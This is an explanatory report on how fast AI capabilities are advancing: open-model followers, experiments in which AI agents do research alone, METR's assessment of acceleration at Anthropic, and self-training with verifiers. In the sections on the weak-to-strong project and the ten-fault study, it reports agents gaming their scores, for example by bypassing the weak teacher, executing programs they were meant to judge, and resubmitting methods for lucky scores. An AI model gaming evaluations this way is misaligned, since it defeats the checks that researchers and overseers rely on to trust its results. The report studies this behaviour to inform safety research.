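If the frontier rises by 15 ECI points a year, which is close to its recent pace, a follower four months behind should be 5 points behind. Suppose the leader is at 160 and the follower at 155 when the leader runs out of money and stops. The follower can still learn from the leader's existing models, so it reaches 160 four months later.

A follower that can only copy then stays at 160, but one whose own research adds 6 points a year keeps improving, though more slowly than when it had a leader to follow.

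| Months after the leader stops | Follower, if the leader had continued | Follower that only copies | Follower that adds 6 points a year by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 155 | 155 | 155 |
| 4 | 160 | 160 | 160 |
| 8 | 165 | 160 | 162 |
| 12 | 170 | 160 | 164 |

Epoch AI has measured an average gap of 8 points since January 2026, not 5. At 15 points a year, the follower would need more than six months to close it. The gap in points and the gap in months can disagree because the frontier moves in jumps. Just after a large jump, an open model may be many points behind the newest closed model but level with one from a few months earlier.

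The follower's own rate of progress matters most here. The example assumes 6 points a year, but nobody knows the real figure. The rate is probably well above zero, since Chinese developers have published useful methods of their own, including much of the recipe for R1. But DeepSeek began serious work on reasoning models after OpenAI had shown that they worked. Knowing that something is possible saves a follower many failed experiments, even if it never sees an answer from the leader's model.

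The strong form of this view requires a company with a small budget to repeatedly be the first to reach important new capabilities. The leading companies' rising budgets don't prove that this is impossible. Those companies may be spending more to make larger advances, or to make them sooner, when smaller advances would have been affordable on a small budget.

### Who would pay for the next frontier model

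Cheap models make it easier to enter the industry. In a year, MiniMax and Z.ai each spent less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on research and training compute in 2024, and both now compete with it for some customers. More developers can try more ideas, and open models let university researchers and start-ups study and modify systems they could never have trained. Some of those ideas may help the leading developers too.

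Copying also reduces what the leader earns from going first. Tom's Hardware notes that companies that have invested heavily in AI don't want a rival to extract the value of their work and release it for anyone to use. Suppose a model costs $3 billion to develop and earns $500 million a month after running costs until a cheap equivalent appears, then $100 million a month. If the equivalent takes a year to appear, the developer earns $6 billion in the first year. If it takes four months, the developer earns $2.8 billion in that year, which is less than the model cost to develop. Investors who expected the shorter lead might refuse to finance the model, which would leave the follower without a model to copy.

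The leading AI companies have kept raising money so far, and Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in early 2026 even though open models were only about four months behind. Many customers evidently pay for the best model available, or for reliability and support that cheaper suppliers don't offer. That could change if models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 become good enough for most paid work, because further improvements would then be worth less to customers.

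Distillation can also make a frontier model more profitable. A company that trains an expensive model can distill it into cheaper ones and sell those to people who would never have paid for the original. The more of these it sells, the more it can afford to invest in its next frontier model.

Leading developers could protect their advantage by keeping their strongest models private. Rivals then couldn't train on those models' answers, and the developer could still use the models for its own research. But a private model brings in no customers, so the company would have to pay for its next chips by selling weaker models or persuade investors to wait for a return.

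## What AI systems achieve when they do research alone

A developer that keeps its best model for its own research benefits only if the model can do research well without constant help. Several groups have tested this by giving AI agents a research problem and leaving them to work on it for hours or days. Agents have mostly done best when people had already chosen the goal and a way to score progress. When agents were given only a question to answer, they did the practical work competently but reached poor conclusions.

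### Making training code faster

Anthropic gives every new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, while Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic doesn't give the cost of Claude's attempts.

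A 52-fold gain on this task doesn't mean Claude could make Anthropic's real training 52 times faster. Anthropic says in a footnote that the size of the gain depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that comparing models with each other and with a person is more informative. Even the comparison with a person covers only a day's work, and a person with a week might get well past a 4-fold gain.

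The NanoGPT speedrun leaves much less room for improvement. It is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors cut the time from about 45 minutes to under 2, a 33-fold speedup, through 82 successive improvements. METR (2026) estimated that this took about 1,650 hours of human work, or $250,000 at $150 an hour, based on interviews with two leading contributors and an AI model's assessment of the code changes. At first, contributors could borrow known techniques, and each 1% gain cost around $200 of labour. From about the 19th record, each 1% gain cost around $2,500, and most of the time went into ideas that failed.

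METR then ran six AI models as agents and asked them to improve on the 78th record, giving each up to $10,000 to spend over five days. METR chose a recent record because, in earlier runs that started from a 2024 record, models had recalled what people did next. One of those models wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements".

Many of the agents' apparent gains came from chance variation in run times and disappeared when METR repeated the runs. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had not made training any faster, while GPT-5.5 had made it about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. A person, at $2,500 for each 1%, would have made it about 4% faster for $10,000.

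METR calls the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement the agent's expenditure horizon. For Opus 4.8 it was about $3,300, so the agent achieved more on smaller budgets and a person achieved more on larger ones. This estimate depends heavily on how much human effort each improvement is assumed to take. If each 1% improvement costs people $10,000, Opus 4.8's horizon rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. METR thinks it probably underestimated the human effort because it left out background reading and discussion. The agents may therefore be more competitive than they look.

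The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the agents' ideas, but described the changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs". The best was GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that loads the training data, which the model found by timing each training step. The maintainer rejected other ideas as too closely fitted to the contest's target, such as a trick that stopped updating part of the network just before it reached the target.

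The agents also used a lot of computing power to find these gains. Experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs, which METR attributes partly to its inefficient set-up. The two contributors it interviewed had each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips for all their records, and one told METR that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute.

Claude gained a factor of 52 in one test and 1.5% in the other. Scoring can't explain the difference, because both tests have an exact score. The tests used different models, but they also began with different code. In the speedrun, METR's agents had to improve on nearly two years of work by dozens of people, some of whom had already used AI. A leading laboratory's training code has probably had at least as much attention, so the speedrun is the better guide to how much agents could improve it.

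Newer agents may do better. METR did not test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests models on unfamiliar games without instructions, Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%.

### Inventing methods for a scored problem

In an Anthropic project, people chose the problem and how to score the results, and the agents had to invent the methods. The problem was whether a weak model can teach a stronger one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In the main experiment, the weak model judged which of two chat answers was better, often wrongly, and the strong model learned from these judgements. The strong model scored 0 if it was no better than the weak model and 1 if it did as well as it would have with correct judgements. For example, if the weak model were right 60%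 of the time and a strong model trained on correct judgements were right 80% of the time, a score of 0.5 would mean that the strong model taught by the weak one was right 70% of the time.

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues report that two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a score of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 after working in parallel for five days, or 800 hours in total, at a cost of about $18,000 in model use and computing. Some of their methods were simple. One, which scored 0.68, trained the strong model first on the half of the examples that the teacher was most confident about, then on all of them.

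The agents had far more working hours than the two researchers and could have their answers scored without limit. Each agent also got a different, deliberately vague suggestion to start from, such as changing how much weight each example gets. Without these suggestions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under three times the human result. The agents did worse when the researchers prescribed a detailed workflow.

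The agents' methods worked less well outside the setting where the agents developed them. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics but 0.47 on code, and that the second-best made the results on code worse. Wen and colleagues also tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The score rose by half a point, which could have been chance. They tested only one idea, and they suspect that they asked Sonnet 4 for its preferences too crudely. But they say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data used to develop them.

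Some agents raised their scores without solving the problem. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it bypassed the weak teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Another, which had to predict whether a program was correct, ran the program instead. The researchers had to find and disqualify these entries.

People proposed research directions for the project, chose a problem that suited automation, built datasets that were hard to cheat on, and caught the agents that cheated anyway. Clark understated their role when he wrote in his newsletter, Import AI (2026), that proposing research directions was the only meaningful part people had played.

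### Whether agents still need human ideas

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to reduce ten known faults in small open models, such as lying under pressure or agreeing with a user who is wrong. A team had up to 48 hours for each fault, and each method could use about half an hour of training on one chip.

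Chen and colleagues chose three to five benchmarks for each fault. They scored a method by how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score it closed, and gave it zero overall unless it improved the model's score on every benchmark. The agents could not train the model on benchmark questions or on a stronger model's answers. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that made the model clearly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

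For all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. Together they covered seven of the faults. The agents' best method beat the best human one on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. But the researchers never saw how their ideas scored and couldn't revise them, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, some of which would have done well by luck. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat this as a direct contest. A researcher costs about $150 an hour and an agent about $4 in model use, so five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost about $960, plus the chips.

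Chen and colleagues also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and compared them with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups did about equally well, so these agents, unlike those in the weak-to-strong project, apparently gained nothing from human suggestions about where to start.

The agents still depended on earlier human research. Every run began with a survey of published papers, and 98% of the methods for reducing a model's tendency to agree with users built on an existing technique. When Chen and colleagues removed the survey in a single test run, the agents closed 20.7% of the gap instead of 29.4%. One run is weak evidence, but it suggests that published papers helped the agents more than new advice did.

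In a smaller trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model, which is closer to a model helping to build its successor. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and brought the early version to 65% on a safety audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full safety training. Sonnet 5 was optimising for that same audit, which covered only the ten faults, so its training data may have worked less well on problems the audit didn't include.

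### When nobody supplies a score

Opus 4.8 did much worse in an experiment that gave it a question but no score to improve. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*) took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data.

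For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, separate credits for chips, and web access. The original authors, who had spent months on the same questions, then graded its paper as they would a conference submission. The paper on personas got 2 out of 6 and the paper on tables got 1, both clear rejections.

The agents handled the engineering well. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. Most of the collaborators Kirgis and colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents' first ideas were also reasonable and resembled the authors' own early approaches.

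The agents gave up on ideas too quickly after a poor first test. They used small datasets, often artificial or hand-picked, which can easily miss a real effect, yet they treated a poor result as proof that the idea was wrong. The agent working on tables tried six approaches and discarded all of them within 14 hours. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist, which Viet Nguyen, the author who graded it, called "a huge leap". The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a direction after five. Both agents tried their most ambitious ideas first, so discarding ideas too quickly left them with the least interesting ones.

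The agents also made poor use of criticism. An AI reviewer read their drafts over fifteen rounds and never recommended acceptance. It noticed many of the faults the human graders found, but listed them alongside many minor complaints. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, when they needed to run a better experiment or start again. They had the time and money to do so. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, and one declared its paper complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection. Over the six days they also lost track of their instructions, and both papers exceeded the nine-page limit.

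GPT-5.6 Sol made different budgeting mistakes when Kirgis and colleagues gave it the question about tables. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving little to test the best one properly. It did find real data, but it made no new contribution either.

The sample was only two papers, and the graders knew that AI had written them and had their own preferred answers to the questions. The agents had to submit a paper, so they couldn't just report failure. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. These biases could have affected the marks, but they don't explain why an agent abandoned six approaches in 14 hours. It is unclear whether newer models would do the same. Kirgis and colleagues planned further tests with Opus 5 and Fable 5, though Anthropic has deliberately limited Fable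 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

### Why a score helps so much

If an agent's experiments take half an hour and are scored reliably, it can try 150 methods and keep the best without having to predict which are promising or judge the results itself. Anthropic suggests that trying many ideas might make up for a lack of research taste. Without a score, an agent has to work out whether a disappointing result means the idea is bad or the test was too small. Kirgis and colleagues' agents repeatedly got this wrong.

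This way of working depends on cheap experiments. METR notes that developers may have to spend millions of dollars on training before they can see whether a change to pretraining helps a frontier model. A laboratory couldn't afford to test 150 such changes, so it would have to choose a few carefully. Small experiments can help with the choice, but their results don't always carry over, as the disappointing trial on Sonnet 4 showed.

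A score can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 2.4% of their agents' 1,601 attempts, mostly agents resubmitting the same method to try for a higher score by chance. They could check the methods on benchmarks that the agents hadn't seen, but many questions about whether an AI system is safe have no such check. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated research on those questions could look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then trust an unsafe system.

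AI reviewers might eventually provide the score that open questions lack. In Kirgis and colleagues' experiment, they consistently rejected bad papers, but nobody knows whether they would have accepted a good one. Showing them the original authors' papers would be an easy way to find out. If they could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts to train agents to do open-ended research.

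### What the tests say about research taste

The most direct test of whether Claude's research taste is improving is Anthropic's next-step comparison, which compared Claude models' next steps with researchers' in sessions on problems such as a training run that kept crashing. Another copy of Claude, which could see how each session had ended, judged whose step was better. The best model won 64% of the time where the researcher had taken a detour, but the models won only about 20% of the time where the researcher had chosen well.

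When the researcher had taken a detour, the judge could see that the researcher's choice had turned out badly, but had only a proposal from the model, which might also have led to a detour. The low figure for good choices, which comes from a separate set of 127 moments, shows that the judge doesn't always favour Claude and that the models often fail to match a good decision.

Nobody knows at the time which decisions will turn out to be detours. If researchers go wrong at a quarter of their decisions and a laboratory always follows the model instead, these percentages imply that the model's step would be better about 31% of the time. It would be better more than half the time only if the researchers went wrong at more than about two thirds of their decisions. The model could still be valuable as a second opinion for a researcher who can recognise a better suggestion.

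The rise from 51% to 64% in five months is more encouraging. Both figures come from the same 129 moments, and each has a margin of error of about 8 or 9 points, so the models have probably improved, but by an uncertain amount.

Taste also covers several abilities, and agents are better at some than others. They can propose sensible ideas, as they did in experiments by Chen and colleagues and by Kirgis and colleagues. When Chen and colleagues accepted only methods that an AI judge considered novel, the agents' winning methods were rated more novel than the researchers' ideas. In a later safety audit, the novel method did much better than the usual one on one fault and worse on another. Agents seem weaker at deciding which results to trust and when to abandon an approach. None of these experiments tested whether an agent can choose a problem worth solving.

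### What the agents took over

In all of these studies, agents wrote the code and ran the experiments, which used to take up much of a researcher's time. The studies differed in how much else the agents did.

| Part of the research | Speed tests | Weak-to-strong project | Ten safety faults | Unpublished papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | People | People | People | People |
| Deciding how to measure progress | People | People | People | Agents |
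| Finding a method | Agents | Agents, with vague suggestions from people | Agents, with the help of published research | Agents, without success |
| Running the experiments | Agents | Agents | Agents | Agents |
| Judging the result | Programs; in the speedrun, people as well | A program, with people looking for cheating | Programs and AI judges | The original authors |

When solutions can be scored reliably and with few resources, agents can also do much of the work of inventing methods. People then spend more of their time designing tests. This could still require a lot of labour, because benchmarks need adjusting for each model and get too easy as models improve, as Chen and colleagues found. AI may take over some of that work too. Chen and colleagues propose, but have not built, a system that would turn a few examples of a newly discovered fault into a realistic test.

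How much this matters depends on how much of AI development consists of problems that a developer can score. Favaro and Clark think most progress comes from small, repeated improvements, which would suit the agents' strengths. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended research. A laboratory could find out by listing the changes that improved its latest model and counting how many began with a measure somebody had already chosen.

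## Whether AI is already speeding up progress inside the laboratories

Tests of AI agents cover one research problem at a time, but a laboratory works on many at once, so outsiders need the laboratory's own records to find out whether AI is speeding up its work as a whole. In August 2026, Anthropic gave METR access to many of its records. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before and that AI was probably the main reason, but Anthropic has kept most of the evidence secret.

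### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews with Anthropic's staff.

The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's summary of the data it received from Anthropic: benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient pretraining and reinforcement learning had become, staff numbers, training compute, and spending on running agents. Two Anthropic researchers who study AI's effect on the company's research collected data and met METR frequently. METR believes that nobody at Anthropic knows the subject better than they do.

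METR worked only from records and interviews. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. Anthropic refused a few of METR's requests for data and, midway through, dropped a planned check of how it divides its compute between making models more capable and making them safer.

METR then sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic could remove anything not already public, and METR could tell readers about the removals. METR states in the public version, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, and forecasts for future models. Readers therefore can't check most of the reasoning behind METR's published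 conclusions.

### Comparing the pace before and after October 2025

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025. It included unreleased models, dating each from the day most Anthropic employees could first use it. The Indian Express reports that three of these models finished training between July and October 2026.

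Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

This interval understates the uncertainty because it covers only possible errors in each model's score. The result also depends on METR's assumption about how the difficulty of the benchmark tasks varies. Treating the newest tasks as only slightly harder than the old ones gives a lower estimate of progress than treating them as much harder. When METR changed this assumption, the result ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. At 1.1, the past year would have brought only about as much progress as 13 months did earlier.

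| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement of Anthropic | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise METR |

The unreleased models make it less plausible that Anthropic made one large jump with Mythos Preview and otherwise kept to its old pace, because rapid growth continued after that model. According to thezvi, including the newest unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The public models alone could still fit a single jump, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggests a possible reason. Mythos Preview appears to belong to a new, larger class of models, so it may have used more compute than Anthropic's usual trend would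 predict. Progress could then have slowed again with the next models.

METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. Anthropic's earlier progress may look slower than it was, which would make the later acceleration look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case its scores could be the better guide. METR also acknowledges that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If so, some of the acceleration could be Anthropic catching up, which would not make the frontier advance faster.

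### Why METR thinks AI is the main cause

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. If Anthropic's pace has doubled, the guess implies that the company would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It has said less publicly about hiring, which one Anthropic researcher named as probably the biggest factor. METR thinks that causes other than AI played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew afterwards. Anthropic's staff disagree about how much of the speed-up comes from AI. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this assessment, notes that the passages Anthropic removed include METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the present pace.

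The interviews at least show how AI could have sped up progress. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, but that they now try far more ideas because AI writes the code. METR saw no evidence that a shortage of chips, data or new algorithms would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. However, it has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

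Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people. AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions to the main parts of training by itself, but researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

### Reasons for doubt

McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and he accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued in his statement, reproduced by ETV Bharat, that the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could give other companies "a roadmap" for going faster. That concern is reasonable, but the redactions leave the public dependent on METR's word. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi supports the idea. McCandlish also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

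Anthropic had a financial interest in the result, since investors may pay more for a company whose models are improving ever faster. Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public later in November 2026, in what could be the largest such sale ever, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. It also chose which data to share, although METR had sole control of the methods and conclusions.

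METR relies on donations and took no payment for the assessment, but it has some ties to Anthropic. It used free tokens from the company, mostly to analyse data. One team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledges that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies.

These ties are less worrying because METR's team, according to thezvi, had not expected to find a substantial acceleration. Most of the team came to believe that the pace had doubled, but some disagreed.

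AECI also consists largely of well-specified tasks with checkable answers, so Salvaggio's doubts about such benchmarks apply to it. But the index could understate progress too, because Anthropic's models now solve so much of some benchmarks that further improvement barely shows. METR cites signs that AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

The acceleration also did not happen on a fixed stock of chips. Training compute could have kept growing at its old rate, and, as Dean Ball pointed out, laboratories have also expanded the compute that runs their agents. METR's result is therefore evidence that AI speeds up progress at a company that is rapidly buying chips, but not that progress would accelerate without those purchases.

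### How much code AI writes

Anthropic had been publishing its own figures for months before METR's assessment. In June 2026 it reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its shared code base. It also said Claude succeeded at 76% of the hardest and least specified coding tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. Tom's Hardware points out that these figures are self-reported and unaudited, and that Anthropic published them days after filing to go public.

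The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If Claude writes code that a person could have written in a few minutes, the share rises but the researcher saves little time.

Anthropic also measured how much code each person merged per day, and found that it was about eight times as much in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Anthropic warned that this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because the measure counts lines of code without assessing their quality.

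Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, thinks the eightfold figure still implies a large gain. He finds that, under standard economic models, coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, assuming each line of code is as good and as compact as before 2025. For example, if code and all other work matter equally, and extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

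The result depends on the assumption about quality. If Claude uses twice as many lines as a person would for the same job, the real increase in code is fourfold, and the same formula gives a factor of 2. Kwa presents the argument as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. He says that Claude has checked the mathematics but no second person has.

### Asking the staff

Anthropic has also asked its employees how much AI helps them. *Anthropic Engineers Sound the Alarm About AI* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the 132 engineers the company surveyed in August 2025 could completely hand over at most a fifth of their tasks, mostly tedious ones. By the spring of 2026, staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. In October, users of the best internal model put their gain at about 12 times on average, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months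 earlier.

The October figure comes from informal polls on the company's Slack, in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. People who like working with AI may be more likely to vote, and few voters can know how long a task would have taken without AI.

METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal survey in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, objecting to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make, and no longer objects to how Anthropic presented the evidence. It still recommends a larger sample and more precise answer options.

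An experiment could avoid some of these problems by randomly deciding which tasks a developer may use AI for and comparing completion times. But METR (2026) found a different bias when it tried this in late 2025. Developers chose which tasks to enter, and some left out those they would hate to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. Leaving out such tasks makes AI look less useful than it is, so experiments of this kind may understate the gain, while surveys may exaggerate it.

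The meaning of a fourfold gain in productivity is also unclear. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, proposes a strict definition. AI would have to benefit Anthropic as much as if its technical staff had no AI but could do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. In April 2026 Redwood Research thought it very unlikely that AI was helping this much. A researcher can truthfully report finishing a task in a quarter of the time without meeting this standard, because AI may not help with the next task, or the task may be a less valuable one that was worth trying only because AI made it quicker.

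### What a doubled pace implies about researchers

Cotra approaches the question from the other end and asks how much AI must be helping researchers if Anthropic's overall pace has doubled.

Capabilities grow through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If compute still contributes one unit, doubling total progress to four units requires three from algorithms, so algorithms must improve three times as fast as before. Cotra estimates two to three times, which allows for doubt about how large the acceleration is and how much of it is due to AI.

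Better algorithms require both researchers and experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so if experimental compute stays fixed, labour has to increase by the square of the desired gain. Making algorithms improve two to three times as fast would therefore require AI to make researchers four to nine times as productive. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to about ten times, though she stresses that it could be substantially more or less.

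That is close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported. Under the same assumptions, but without the allowance for harder ideas, a fourfold gain for researchers would make progress 1.5 times as fast. This agrees with Anthropic's view in the spring that such a gain would less than double its pace. A 12-fold gain would make progress about 2.2 times as fast.

The agreement is suggestive, but it depends on a convenient assumption about how much labour matters. If labour had half the weight of experiments, a 12-fold gain would make algorithms improve only 2.3 times as fast, and overall progress would be about 1.6 times as fast. Either result fits METR's range of 1.3 to 3, so the overall pace can't confirm what the staff reported.

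### Who leads the research

The share of research that AI leads is a more direct measure of automation. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. thezvi quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly automates nearly all of it by the end of that year.

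Such a forecast assumes that the remaining work is similar to the work Claude already leads. A laboratory would hand over the easiest projects first, and the last few could take much longer. Leading a quarter of the work also doesn't mean producing a quarter of the progress, because a single improvement to pretraining can be worth more than a hundred small repairs.

The automated research intern that OpenAI announced in September works under human direction by definition. Help Net Security reported that a person had stepped in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. OpenAI has said that it is "making strong progress" towards its automated AI researcher, according to The Indian Express. METR's assessment covers only Anthropic, so it can't confirm any of this.

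### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at which the pace of progress has doubled and AI is the plausible cause. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed. Benzinga (2026) reported that the company was less confident in this assessment than before because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further gains.

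Anthropic's private version of the report was less definite. According to Brinsa, the company's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

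METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold.

In early November, Anthropic said in its share-sale prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that the company had already met it.

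The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI doubling the pace of progress. METR's central estimate of the overall pace is at the threshold of twice the old rate, with plausible values on both sides. If AI accounts for 80% of the increase, it has raised the pace from about 1.2 times the old rate to 2 times, a factor of about 1.7. A strict reader could say that AI alone has not yet doubled Anthropic's progress. But the policy, as Cotra summarises it, requires only that AI is plausibly the cause of the doubling. McCandlish said the company's own analysis would explain where it stands.

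### A faster laboratory that still needs its researchers

A company can cross this threshold and still depend on its researchers. If Anthropic switched off its AI systems, METR's guess implies that it would fall back to about 1.2 times its old pace, perhaps after a difficult period while its staff relearned how to work without them. If it kept the AI systems but lost its researchers, it would lose the people who still make or direct the most important contributions to training. Nobody has estimated how fast it would then improve its models, and that speed can't be worked out from a measure of how quickly people and AI progress together.

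Tracking individual improvements would provide more useful evidence. Anthropic could record which changes to its next model an agent proposed, tested and judged without a person stepping in, and how much each change added to the model's abilities. METR saw internal documents on autonomous contributions like these, but the public version of its assessment doesn't include how much the contributions added.

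## Whether models can improve from their own output

Anthropic's recent progress came from people and AI working together. If models could learn from their own work, a laboratory might need fewer researchers and less new human data for each new generation of models. Models can already learn this way to some extent in mathematics and coding, where a program can check the results.

### Keeping the answers that pass

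Most methods of self-training repeat four steps:

1. The model writes many answers to each question.
2. A verifier checks the answers and discards those that fail.
3. A training program adjusts the model's weights to make the surviving answers more likely.
4. The new model answers more questions, and the cycle starts again.

STaR, an early version of this procedure, kept the worked solutions that reached a known correct answer and trained the model on them. Reinforcement learning is similar but can also make failed answers less likely.

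Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers and 200 are right. A verifier passes all the right answers but also 5% of the 800 wrong ones, which is 40. The next training set has 240 answers, of which 17% are wrong. In general, if the model is right with probability p and the verifier passes every right answer and a fraction f of wrong ones, the wrong share of the training set is f(1−p) ÷ (f(1−p) + p).

| Share of the model's answers that are right | Verifier passes 1% of wrong answers | 5% | 20% |
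|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1% wrong | 5% wrong | 17% wrong |
| 20% | 4% wrong | 17% wrong | 44% wrong |
| 5% | 16% wrong | 49% wrong | 79% wrong |

A verifier that works well on easy questions can produce poor training data on hard ones, where the model has the most to learn.

Even so, a training set that is 17% wrong may be useful to a model that is wrong 80% of the time. But the mistakes left in the set are the ones the verifier accepted, and training on them makes them more common. In the second round, the model might get 30% of 1,000 answers right, while the verifier accepts 20% of the wrong ones. The training set would then contain 300 right answers and 140 wrong ones, so the share that is wrong would rise from 17% to 32% even though the model had improved.

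A verifier that checks only final answers also accepts correct answers reached by luck through bad reasoning. Checking each step would catch more of these, but step-by-step labels cost more to produce.

### A model that sets its own problems

In the basic procedure, somebody has to supply the questions. In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes the questions as well as the answers. Each task consists of a short program, an input and an output. The model might write a program that doubles a number and adds 3, and choose 4 as the input. Python runs the program and returns 11. The model then has to predict the output, find an input that gives 11, or reconstruct the program from several inputs and outputs. Python checks its answer.

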